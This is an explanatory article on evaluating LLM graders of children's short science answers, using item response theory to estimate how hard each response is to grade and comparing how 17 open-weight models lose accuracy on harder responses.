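# Comparing LLM graders by how their accuracy falls on harder responses

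## What an LLM grader does and what an average score leaves out

An LLM grader is a large language model that marks responses to questions. It usually also reads a reference answer or a marking scheme, and it returns a label, a score or a preference between two responses. The responses may come from students or other models. Researchers who work with model-written responses often call the grader a judge or a verifier.

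In education, LLM graders mark short answers and essays. AI developers use them to score benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) when the answers are free text that a program cannot match against a key. Developers also use them in training, where the grader scores a model's answers and those scores become the reward used to update the model. A grader's mistakes therefore affect students' marks, published rankings of models and the behaviour of the models it helps to train.

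Researchers usually compare graders by a single number, such as the percentage of responses each one grades correctly. Two graders with the same score can fail on different responses. One may be nearly perfect on clear answers and very poor on ambiguous ones, while the other makes a moderate number of mistakes on both. To see the difference, some researchers sort the responses by how hard they are to grade and measure how each grader's accuracy changes from the easiest to the hardest.

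### Grading one short answer

SciEntsBank is a collection of about 10,000 answers that schoolchildren gave to 197 science questions. In one exercise the children had taken apart "mock rocks", and the question was: "How did you separate the salt from the water?" The reference answer reads: "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, used the collection for a competition in automatic grading, in which a system had to give each response one of five labels:

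- correct, for a complete and accurate paraphrase of the reference answer
- partially correct incomplete, for a response with some of the required information but not all of it
- contradictory, for a response that explicitly conflicts with the reference answer
- irrelevant, for a response that is about the subject but lacks the necessary information
- non-domain, for a response with no subject content, such as "I don't know"

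A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, includes the children's answers. One child wrote "The water dried up and left the salt", which is plainly correct. Another wrote "Poured the top of the vial out", which is irrelevant. A third explained that you put a little of the water "in a cup and leave it overnight", which is hard to grade. The child mentions neither evaporation nor salt, but water in an open cup does evaporate, and a generous reader will see the right method in the answer. The official label is "partially correct incomplete".

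A fourth child wrote "By letting it sit in a dish for a day", which describes much the same procedure as the cup response, but its official label is "irrelevant". A grader that gives both responses the same label must get at least one of them wrong.

The official verdict, or gold label, is the one researchers treat as correct when they test a grader, and it usually comes from human experts. For SciEntsBank, Dzikovska and colleagues used automatic rules to convert an older, finer set of annotations to the five labels, then revised the results by hand. Four organisers went through about 100 examples together to agree on a standard, and one of them then checked the whole test set. When a grader is marked wrong on a response like the cup left overnight, its verdict may only differ from one careful person's judgment.

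An LLM grader needs little more than instructions to do this task. In *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, Kortemeyer (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was an assistant grading short student answers. The prompt defined the labels, included the question, the reference answer and the students' answers, and requested a table of grades. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had to choose exactly one of the five labels for every response in SciEntsBank and in Beetle, a similar collection from a tutoring program on basic electricity.

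### The usual summary numbers

Accuracy is the share of responses on which the grader's label matches the gold label. It averages over responses, and each response counts once.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the grader's uses of the label that are correct, and recall, the share of the responses deserving the label that the grader gives it to. According to the label counts on Hugging Face's *SciEntsBank* page, only 23 of the 5,835 test responses are non-domain. Those responses make up 0.4% of the accuracy figure, but the non-domain label would make up a fifth of a five-label macro-F1. Dzikovska and colleagues left the label out of their macro-average on SciEntsBank for that reason.

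Cohen's kappa also averages over responses, but it then corrects for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between grader and gold labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement they would reach by handing out labels at random at their usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa can give very different impressions of the same grader. A grader that calls every response correct is useless, but its accuracy on the SciEntsBank test data is 42%, because 42% of the responses are correct. Its macro-F1 over four labels is about 0.15, since its F1 is zero on three of them, and its kappa is exactly 0.

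Quadratic weighted kappa is for scores with a natural order, such as 0 to 3 points. It averages the squared distance between the grader's score and the human score over all responses, and compares the result with the distance that chance would produce. The formula in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) simplifies to

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2 f_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2 g_{ab}}$$

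Here $f_{ab}$ is the share of responses that got score $a$ from one rater and $b$ from the other, and $g_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance. Because the distance is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The measure does not suit the five SciEntsBank labels, because "irrelevant" and "contradictory" have no obvious order.

Educational researchers still rely heavily on quadratic weighted kappa. It was the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed, and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled 890 quadratic weighted kappa results on children's short answers. Testing programmes generally accept values above 0.70 and count values above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

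Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when agreement is high. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) mentions this as the "kappa paradox". Suppose experts call 95 of 100 responses correct, and a grader also calls 95 correct but rejects a different five. They agree on 90% of the responses, but kappa is slightly below zero. The essay scores in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) bunched around the mean, so the paper also reported how often two scores fell within one point of each other.

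All four measures pool easy and hard responses. Kortemeyer's results are a typical example. With only two labels, correct and incorrect, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.744 for the label "correct" on SciEntsBank and 0.611 on Beetle. When Kortemeyer withheld the reference answer, F1 fell to 0.731 on SciEntsBank and rose to 0.651 on Beetle. These scores show that GPT-4 did better on SciEntsBank and that the reference answer did not always help, but they don't show whether GPT-4 failed on the muddled answers or the clear ones.

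### Three things that "difficulty" can mean

Grading difficulty is how likely graders are to mark a given response wrongly. It is a property of the response, and it is easy to confuse with question difficulty, which is how hard the question is for the people who answer it, and with answer quality, which is how good the response is by the marking scheme.

How hard a question is to answer can differ from how hard a response to it is to grade. The response "I do not know" is easy to grade, however hard the question. *Determinants of grader agreement* (Padó and Padó, 2021), a study of when two human graders agree, gives an example of an easy question with a response that is hard to grade. A quiz for US immigrants asked "What is one reason the original colonists came to America?", which needs only recall. One person answered "gold". The accepted answers include "economic opportunity", so graders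 have to decide whether gold falls under it.

Padó and Padó did not find that harder questions reliably cause more disagreement. When they pooled tests of subject knowledge, disagreement tended to be higher on harder questions, but the trend was not statistically significant. In reading-comprehension tests, disagreement was lower on harder questions. However, those questions came mostly from one collection whose graders were more consistent to begin with, so the result may be weak evidence about the effect of difficulty itself.

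Grading difficulty also differs from answer quality, since partly correct answers can be harder to grade than either the best or the worst ones. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI graders with a biology expert on explanations worth up to ten points, one for each idea that the response should contain. On a question about anaemia, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the expert on all ten points when the response deserved full marks. It differed from the expert on an average of 0.7 points when the response deserved none, and 2.6 when it deserved six.

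Responses of the same quality can also differ in how hard they are to grade. In the salt and water example, "The water evaporated and left salt crystals" and "I put it on the evaporating dish" both have the gold label "correct". The first nearly repeats the reference answer, while the second requires the grader to infer that the water evaporated and the salt stayed behind.

### Two graders with the same average

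Suppose someone sorts 300 responses into three bands of 100 by how hard they are to grade, and two imaginary graders, A and B, mark all of them.

| | Easy band | Middle band | Hard band | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 95% | 80% | 35% | 70% |
| Grader B | 78% | 70% | 62% | 70% |

Each row of the table can be plotted as a degradation curve, which shows a grader's accuracy across the difficulty bands, from easiest to hardest. A's curve starts near the top of the chart, falls 15 points by the middle band, and then falls another 45 by the hard band. B's curve starts 17 points lower than A's and falls 8 points at each step. The two curves cross between the middle band and the hard one.

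The slope of a curve is the average change in accuracy from one band to the next. It is (35 − 95) / 2 = −30 percentage points per band for A and (62 − 78) / 2 = −8 for B. Cong and colleagues use five bands and take the slope of the straight line that best fits the five accuracies. With three bands, that method gives the same slopes, but with five, its result can differ slightly from the average change.

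Graders A and B each make 90 mistakes. A makes 5 in the easy band, 20 in the middle and 65 in the hard, while B's are spread more evenly, at 22, 30 and 38. A teacher who can recheck the hard band by hand would prefer A, because only 25 mistakes would remain, compared with 52 for B. Someone who can't recheck anything and cares most about the hard responses would prefer B.

Other summary scores can also be the same for both graders. If half of the 300 responses are correct and half are incorrect, and each grader splits its 90 mistakes equally between accepting bad responses and rejecting good ones, both graders have a macro-F1 of 0.70 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. Their quadratic weighted kappa is also 0.40, because it equals Cohen's kappa when there are only two labels.

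The reason lies in how an average is built. For any number of bands,

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{\text{bands}} (\text{share of responses in the band}) \times (\text{accuracy in the band})$$

With three equal bands, overall accuracy is the average of the three band accuracies. An overall accuracy of 70% could come from a grader that scores 70% in every band, or from one that scores 100%, 100% and 10%. With five bands, there is still only one equation, but five unknown accuracies.

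Knowing the slope as well as the average narrows the choice of grader but doesn't settle it, because graders that match on both can still differ across the full curve. A grader with accuracies of 100, 70 and 40 has the same average and slope as A, but is 10 points worse in the middle band and 5 points better in each of the others. The tie between A and B also holds only when easy and hard responses are equally common.

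Cong and colleagues found that real LLM graders with similar overall performance lost accuracy at quite different rates as the responses got harder. Because real responses don't come sorted into bands of difficulty, the researchers had to infer how hard each one was from which of the 17 graders had marked it correctly. They did this with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing.

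## Estimating how hard each response is to grade

Exam boards face the same problem with their questions. They can work out how hard a question is from candidates' results. Most candidates get a hard question wrong, and those who get it right tend to do well on the rest of the exam. Item response theory turns this reasoning into a statistical model that estimates every candidate's ability and every question's difficulty together.

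Cong and colleagues treat LLM graders as the candidates and students' responses as the exam questions. One science question can have dozens of responses, each with its own difficulty.

### The Rasch model

The simplest model in the family comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each grader $i$ an ability, $\theta_i$, and each response $j$ a difficulty, $b_j$. The probability that the grader is right depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

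$$P(\text{grader } i \text{ is right on response } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A grader whose ability equals the response's difficulty has a 50% chance of grading it correctly. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below.

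On SciEntsBank, Google's Gemma-3-12B has an estimated ability of 0.805, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has −0.100. For an easy response with $b = -1$, Gemma's difference is 0.805 − (−1) = 1.805, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.805})$ is about 0.86. The same calculation gives the other probabilities:

| | Ability (θ) | Easy response (b = −1) | Average response (b = 0) | Hard response (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.805 | 86% | 69% | 23% |
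| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.100 | 71% | 48% | 11% |

The difference $\theta - b$ is also the natural logarithm of the odds that the grader is right, or its log-odds. The difficulty $b$ cancels out when two graders are compared on the same response, so Gemma's log-odds are 0.905 higher than Llama's on every response, and its odds of being right are $e^{0.905}$, or about 2.5, times as high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, explains that this property lets researchers compare two systems on any set of items with known difficulties if the Rasch model fits the data.

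The model therefore has no parameter for how fast a grader's accuracy falls. In the table, Gemma's accuracy drops 63 percentage points between the easy response and the hard one, and Llama's drops 60, but this small difference comes only from the shape of the logistic curve. Under the model, two graders of equal ability have identical curves, and a stronger grader is more accurate at every difficulty, so the crossing curves of the imaginary graders A and B could not both follow it. Cong and colleagues use the model to sort the responses by difficulty, then count how many each grader got right in each difficulty band. If graders of similar ability have very different slopes, the Rasch model doesn't fully describe them.

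When every grader marks every response, the Rasch model uses only totals. A grader's ability depends on how many responses it got right, not which ones, and a response's difficulty depends on how many graders got it right. A response that only the five strongest graders got right therefore has the same difficulty as one that only the five weakest got right. Counting the graders that got each response right would rank the responses in the same order, but the model also puts abilities and difficulties on a common scale. Cong and colleagues could extend it to allow for graders that do unusually well or badly on particular questions.

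### The graders and their verdicts

The 17 graders came from Google, Qwen, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and OpenChat, and had between 0.8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The researchers built a table with a row for each grader and a column for each response, and entered 1 where the grader's label matched the gold label and 0 where it did not. The gold label for the response about the cup left overnight is "partially correct incomplete", so a grader that answered either "correct" or "irrelevant" would get a 0.

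Cong and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word and so should give the same label every time. An 86% probability therefore means that Gemma should be right on about 86 out of 100 different responses of that difficulty, not that it would be right 86 times if it marked one response 100 times. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that researchers can also measure the probability for a single item by running an AI system on it many times at a higher temperature. They can't do this with people, because people remember the question.

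The table below shows the estimated abilities and overall accuracies of six of the graders.

| Grader | SciEntsBank θ | SciEntsBank accuracy | Beetle θ | Beetle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.805 | 54.6% | 0.487 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.575 | 50.8% | 0.653 | 51.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.309 | 45.5% | 0.084 | 41.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.264 | 44.6% | 0.963 | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.100 | 37.9% | −0.125 | 38.6% |
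| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −1.122 | 19.7% | 0.109 | 41.2% |

On SciEntsBank, ranking all 17 graders by ability (θ) gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. On Beetle, the two orders differ only in small ways. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B has a slightly higher ability than Phi-4-mini but a slightly lower accuracy. θ therefore adds very little to accuracy for comparing graders overall, and the useful new information is the difficulty of each response.

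Ability also depends on the collection. Qwen3.5-0.8B came last on SciEntsBank and eighth on Beetle, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to first.

The panel was weak overall, with an average accuracy of 39.8% on SciEntsBank and 40.5% on Beetle. A grader that called every response correct would do at least as well, scoring between 40% and 42% based on the label counts from Dzikovska and colleagues. Two graders scored about 20% on SciEntsBank, the same as random guessing among five labels. A high $b$ therefore shows that a response is hard for small open-weight models, but it might be easy for a larger model. Cong and colleagues warn readers to interpret the ability scale relative to this particular set of models.

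### Fitting the model

#### Responses to the same question

The Rasch model assumes that verdicts are independent once abilities and difficulties are fixed. Responses to the same question can break this assumption, because the grader compares them all with the same reference answer. One child answered the salt and water question with only "The water dried up", and the gold label on Hugging Face is "correct". A grader that requires a mention of the salt, as in the reference answer, would misgrade this response and every similar one.

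Educational testing has the same problem with reading passages, where one misunderstanding can spoil several answers. A group of items that share a passage is called a testlet. In *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999) pointed out that models which treat these items as independent overstate how precisely they measure a person's ability, because ten mistakes with a single cause are weaker evidence of low ability than ten unrelated mistakes. To correct for this, they added a term for each combination of person and testlet.

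Cong and colleagues treat each question as a testlet:

$$P(y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)})$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the 1 or 0 in the table, $t(j)$ is the question that response $j$ answers, and $u_{i,t(j)}$ is how much better or worse grader $i$ does on that question than expected from its ability. If this term were −0.5 for Gemma on the salt question, Gemma's chance of being right on an easy response to that question ($b = -1$) would fall from 86% to 79%. With 17 graders and 197 questions, SciEntsBank could need up to 3,349 of these terms.

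#### The penalised likelihood

The researchers fitted the model by searching for the abilities, difficulties and question terms that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i,j}\left[y_{ij}\ln p_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\ln(1-p_{ij})\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j b_j^2 + \frac{5}{2}\sum_{i,t} u_{i,t}^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability that grader $i$ is right on response $j$. The first sum measures how badly the probabilities match the verdicts. If the model gives Gemma an 86% chance on a response and Gemma is right, the verdict adds only 0.15 to the total. If Gemma is wrong, it adds about 2.0.

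The other three sums are penalties on extreme values. Without them, a response that all 17 graders got wrong would have infinite difficulty, because raising $b$ would always improve the fit. The penalties have a weight of 1 for abilities and difficulties and 5 for question terms, so a difficulty of 1 adds 0.5 to the total and a question term of 1 adds 2.5. The heavier weight keeps a question term close to zero unless the grader's verdicts on that question give strong evidence for a value further from zero.

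If we use the published abilities and leave out the question terms, a response that every grader got wrong gets an estimated difficulty of about 2. At that difficulty, the model still predicts that about two of the 17 graders will be right. The hard response in the worked example therefore has about the highest difficulty estimate possible with this panel and this penalty.

#### Centring

Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the verdicts alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale. Cong and colleagues set the average ability and the average difficulty to zero within each collection. Gemma's ability of 0.805 on SciEntsBank means that it is better than the average of these 17 graders, and adding stronger graders to the panel would lower that number. Because the average difficulty is set to zero in both collections,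 we can't tell from the estimates whether SciEntsBank or Beetle is harder to grade.

The researchers also centred the question terms so that each question's terms average zero across the graders. If every grader does badly on a question, the model's estimate of how hard its responses are to grade therefore has to rise.

The worked probabilities are probably too high. Abilities and difficulties are both centred and the formula has no separate term for overall accuracy, so it gives an average grader a 50% chance of grading an average response correctly. The real graders averaged 39.8% on SciEntsBank, though a lopsided spread of difficulties could explain part of this gap. Lowering the log-odds by about 0.4 turns 50% into 40%. It would also reduce Gemma's chances from 86% to 80% on the easy response and from 23% to 17% on the hard one. Llama's chances on the same two responses would fall from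 71% to 62% and from 11% to 8%. Gemma's odds would still be about 2.5 times Llama's.

#### Why responses have no discrimination parameter

Some responses separate strong graders from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model, a common extension of the Rasch model, gives each item a discrimination $a_j$ as well as a difficulty:

$$P(y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

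For a response with $b = 0$ and $a = 2$, Gemma would have an 83% chance of grading it correctly and Llama a 45% chance. With $a = 0.5$, their chances would be 60% and 49%, so the response would barely distinguish the two graders.

Cong and colleagues left out discrimination because it would add a second parameter for each of a great many responses. Each response has only 17 verdicts, which would have to support two estimates instead of one. Discrimination is also hard to estimate in this kind of fit. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, an online teaching module, explains that estimating everyone's ability jointly with the item parameters biases the item parameters, especially discrimination.

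The Rasch model can't distinguish a hard response from one with a faulty gold label, because it uses only the total number of graders' matches with that label. If the label is wrong, strong graders may tend to disagree with it while some weak graders match it by luck, but the model doesn't use this pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab describes how Truong and colleagues (2025) searched for faulty benchmark questions by checking whether success on each question correlated with success on the rest of the test. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The same check could find suspicious gold labels among the responses with high estimated difficulty.

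### How stable the estimates are

Cong and colleagues checked the estimates in two ways. In a simulation, they treated the fitted abilities, difficulties and question terms as the true values and used the resulting probabilities to generate an artificial table of right and wrong verdicts. They then fitted the model to that table and compared the new estimates with the true values. They did this ten times for each collection.

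The other check used the real verdicts. The researchers tested the abilities by randomly splitting the responses to each question into two halves, fitting the model to each half and comparing the results. They tested the difficulties by splitting the graders instead, so that two smaller panels rated the same responses. They repeated each split ten times, and the table shows the average correlations.

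| | Simulation, SciEntsBank | Simulation, Beetle | Split halves, SciEntsBank | Split halves, Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader ability | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Response difficulty | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.791 | 0.786 |

The difficulty estimates are noisier than the ability estimates because each difficulty estimate uses only 17 verdicts, while each ability estimate uses every response in the collection. If every grader has a 50% chance of being right on a response, the number of correct verdicts will vary by about two from one set of 17 to another by chance.

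Item response theory can put a figure on this. In the Rasch model, a verdict with probability $p$ of being right carries $p(1-p)$ units of information, and the standard error of an estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A verdict carries at most 0.25 units, so 17 of them carry at most 4.25, and without the penalty the standard error of a difficulty would be at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{17 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.49$$

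The typical errors in the simulation were almost the same, at 0.505 on SciEntsBank and 0.497 on Beetle. The formula gives a standard error of only about 0.03 for an ability estimated from 5,000 verdicts.

An error of 0.5 is large enough to put many responses in the wrong difficulty band. The reported correlation and error on SciEntsBank together imply that the difficulties have a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, the middle fifth of the responses spans only about 0.56. A response placed in the middle band could easily belong in the band above or below, but the panel is much less likely to have confused one of the easiest responses with one of the hardest.

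The split-half correlations for difficulty are lower partly because each half of the panel has only eight or nine graders. The Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to predict how reliable a longer test would be, gives an estimated correlation of about 0.88 between two full panels of 17.

That prediction applies only to panels of similar models. The panel included four Qwen models and three each from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, so a random split often put closely related models in different halves. If related models make the same mistakes, the two halves will agree more than two panels of unrelated models would.

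Neither check tests whether the Rasch model describes the graders well. The simulation assumes the model is true, and the split halves could give similar difficulty estimates even if the scale leaves out something important. The estimates are good enough to sort responses roughly from easy to hard, but a small difference in estimated difficulty between two responses means little. Using the scale to compare the same 17 graders whose verdicts produced it is also somewhat circular.

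### What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out

The model reduces the five labels to right or wrong, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. If the gold label is "correct", a grader that answers "partially correct incomplete" and one that answers "contradictory" both get a 0, although a student would receive very different feedback. The model also doesn't account for whether the graders agree on a wrong label. Suppose 12 of the 17 graders get a response wrong. The difficulty estimate is the same whether they all chose one label or several, even though agreement may mean that the gold label is doubtful or the graders share a bias, while a spread of labels may mean that the response is confusing.

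Cong and colleagues partly make up for this by tabulating which labels the graders confused in each difficulty band. They also suggest future work could use models with more than two outcomes, though such models would have to suit labels without a natural order.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges rate consistently when the prompt changes slightly. Because ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, the study used a graded-response model. Seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated summaries, dialogue, chatbot responses and images. Each judge used an original prompt and three altered versions: one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

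In this model, θ stands for the quality of the text or image, and the versions of the prompt take the place of exam questions. The probability that prompt version $p$ produces a rating of at least $k$ for item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a rating of $k$ or more has a 50% probability. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt version separates good items from bad ones. Choi and colleagues had enough data to estimate a discrimination parameter because each judge had only four prompt versions, each with ratings for a whole collection of items.

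They calculated two measures of consistency for each judge:

- Prompt consistency compares the four versions of the prompt. For each version, the researchers measured how much estimated quality varied among items with the same rating. They then divided the standard deviation of the four results by their average, and accepted values up to 0.10.
- Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between items, as opposed to uncertainty in the estimates. They accepted values of at least 0.70.

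No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed both for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but failed on prompt consistency for coherence, with a value of 0.29. On images, all seven judges had good marginal reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96, but failed on prompt consistency, with values from 0.16 to 1.32. Their ratings separated the images well, but the meaning of a given rating shifted with the wording of the prompt. In a follow-up experiment on dialogue, more detailed instructions tended to make judges less sensitive to wording.

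These tests don't need gold labels, so they are useful where human ratings are scarce. However, a judge that consistently rates long summaries above accurate ones could pass both tests, so Choi and colleagues separately compared the judges' estimates of quality with human ratings. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using a Many-Facet Rasch Model, which also estimates how severe each rater is.

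## How accuracy falls from easy to hard responses in 17 models

Cong and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every response, then divided the responses into five bands of equal size, from band 1 (easiest) to band 5 (hardest). For each of the 17 graders, they calculated the share of responses in each band that the grader labelled correctly. These five accuracies make up its degradation curve.

### From five accuracies to a slope

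Cong and colleagues found the best-fitting line for each curve by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. If $a_k$ is the accuracy in band $k$, the slope of that line is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-3)\,a_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(k-3)^2} = \frac{-2a_1 - a_2 + a_4 + 2a_5}{10}$$

The 3 is the average band number, and the 10 is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4. Suppose a grader scores 82%, 70%, 52%, 26% and 10% in the five bands. Its slope is (−164 − 70 + 26 + 20) / 10 = −18.8 percentage points per band. The average change from one band to the next is (10 − 82) / 4 = −18, which differs because it depends only on the first and last bands.

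The formula gives the two end bands twice the weight of their neighbours and leaves out the middle band. A steady fall and a sudden one can also produce the same slope. The two imaginary graders below have the same average and slope, but one is far better on the hardest responses.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader C | 72% | 62% | 52% | 42% | 32% | 52% | −10 |
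| Grader D | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 12% | 52% | −10 |

The line treats the bands as evenly spaced, but the gaps in difficulty between them vary. If the difficulties on SciEntsBank follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.1, average difficulty rises by about 0.6 from band 3 to band 4 and by about 0.95 from band 4 to band 5. A grader that lost accuracy at a constant rate per unit of difficulty would therefore lose more from band 4 to band 5 than from band 3 to band 4.

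Using more bands shows the shape of a curve in finer detail, but if the difficulty estimates are noisy, many responses end up in the wrong band. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used ten bands for benchmark questions, with difficulties estimated from the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. The standard error of a difficulty estimate can be as low as 0.06 with 1,000 models, but it is about 0.5 with 17 graders. That is almost the width of the middle band when there are five bands, and with ten, the two middle bands would each be only about 0.28 wide.

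### The hardest fifth of SciEntsBank

Cong and colleagues discuss five of the graders band by band. The table shows their accuracy on all SciEntsBank responses and on the hardest fifth (band 5). Because the bands are equal in size, a grader's average accuracy in the other four can be calculated by multiplying its overall accuracy by five, subtracting its accuracy in band 5, and dividing the result by four.

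| Grader | All responses | Bands 1–4 (calculated) | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.6% | 64.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 62.5% | 4.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 49.9% | 60.9% | 5.8% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 44.6% | 51.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

Gemma is the best of the five overall and in band 5, and Llama is the worst on both. The three graders between them are in a completely different order in band 5 than overall. OpenChat is 6.2 points behind Qwen overall, but it gets 15.9% of the hardest responses right, nearly four times Qwen's 4.1%. Qwen leads overall because it is 10.7 points ahead on average in the other four bands.

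Under the Rasch model, Qwen's higher ability should make it more accurate than OpenChat at every level of difficulty. But OpenChat is 11.8 points more accurate in band 5, a gap too large to be sampling noise. If the band holds 1,000 responses, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The full model allows for graders doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, which might explain part of the gap, but a single ability score doesn't show the gap at all.

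The evidence is weaker for the broader finding that graders with similar averages decline at very different rates. Qwen and Phi-3-medium have the closest overall averages in the table, 0.9 points apart, and they are also within 1.7 points of each other in both of the other columns. The clearest contrasts among these five graders all involve OpenChat, but the graders it outperforms in band 5 have averages five or six points higher than its own.

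All five graders score below 20% in band 5, which is worse than random guessing among five labels. Band 5 contains responses that most of the panel got wrong, so a grader that tends to make the same mistakes as the rest of the panel will do very badly there. Random guessing would score about 20% in every band and so have a slope of zero, but that doesn't make it a better way to grade.

Accuracy fell from each band to the next on both SciEntsBank and Beetle. Cong and colleagues sorted the responses using the same verdicts that they then plotted, so the sorting itself produces some of the decline. Declines are often less regular when the difficulty ratings come from a source other than the models' own results. For example, *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had labelled easy, medium or hard by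 the number of reasoning steps required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models.

### A sudden drop on Beetle

OpenChat was the most accurate grader on Beetle, with 57.7% overall. It scored higher than the other graders discussed in both band 4 (67.2%) and band 5 (12.9%). Its accuracy in the first three bands must therefore average 69.5%, barely more than in band 4. If its accuracy never rises from one band to the next, it falls by at most 7 points between band 1 and band 4, compared with 54 points between band 4 and band 5.

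OpenChat's curve resembles that of the imaginary grader D. The same assumption puts its slope between −11.5 and −12.2 points per band, but OpenChat's accuracy doesn't fall at close to that rate anywhere on the curve. Cong and colleagues describe its decline as more gradual than that of the other models, which fits only the first four bands.

The other graders' accuracy fell sooner. Gemma and Phi-3-medium dropped much more sharply after band 3, and Llama was close to zero by band 4. Llama, which ranks in the lower half of the panel, had an overall accuracy of 38.6% on Beetle, 19.1 points below OpenChat, the best grader. If Llama got nothing right in bands 4 and 5, it would average 64.3% in the three easiest bands, only about 5 points below OpenChat, and band 4 alone would account for about 13 of the 19.1 points.

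Of the graders discussed, Gemma had the best average accuracy on SciEntsBank and OpenChat had the best on Beetle, and each was also the most accurate in that collection's hardest band. The averages alone would therefore have been enough to pick the best of these graders for hard responses. The curves are more useful for choosing among the other graders and for seeing how poorly even the best one does on the hardest fifth.

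### Whether a steep decline is a fault

Cong and colleagues treat a gradual decline in accuracy as a sign of robustness. They suggest that if two graders have similar averages, the one whose accuracy falls more gradually may be better suited to practical use. But if two graders have the same average, the one that is more accurate on hard responses must be less accurate on some of the easier ones. Which grader is better then depends on which mistakes do more harm.

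Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, took nearly the opposite view of similar curves for AI systems that play video games. Their proposed measure, generality, is high when a system is consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones. A pocket calculator fails on numbers too long for its display, but people still consider it a general tool for multiplication. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would seem much less general, even if it solved some harder problems.

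A grader could be uneven in the same way. If it understood electricity well and biology badly, it would get some hard electricity responses right and some easy biology responses wrong. Its curve would be flatter than that of a grader with even skills and the same average accuracy. Cong and colleagues would interpret the flatter curve as greater robustness, even though it came from a gap in the grader's knowledge.

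Psychologists had the same disagreement about human test-takers decades earlier. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* (Bell, 1982) compared two ways of treating the slope of a person's curve. One school treated the slope as a real trait of the person, called person reliability. A steep slope meant that the person reliably answered questions correctly below a certain difficulty and failed those above it. The other school used the Rasch model and treated any variation in slope as a sign that the data didn't fit the model.

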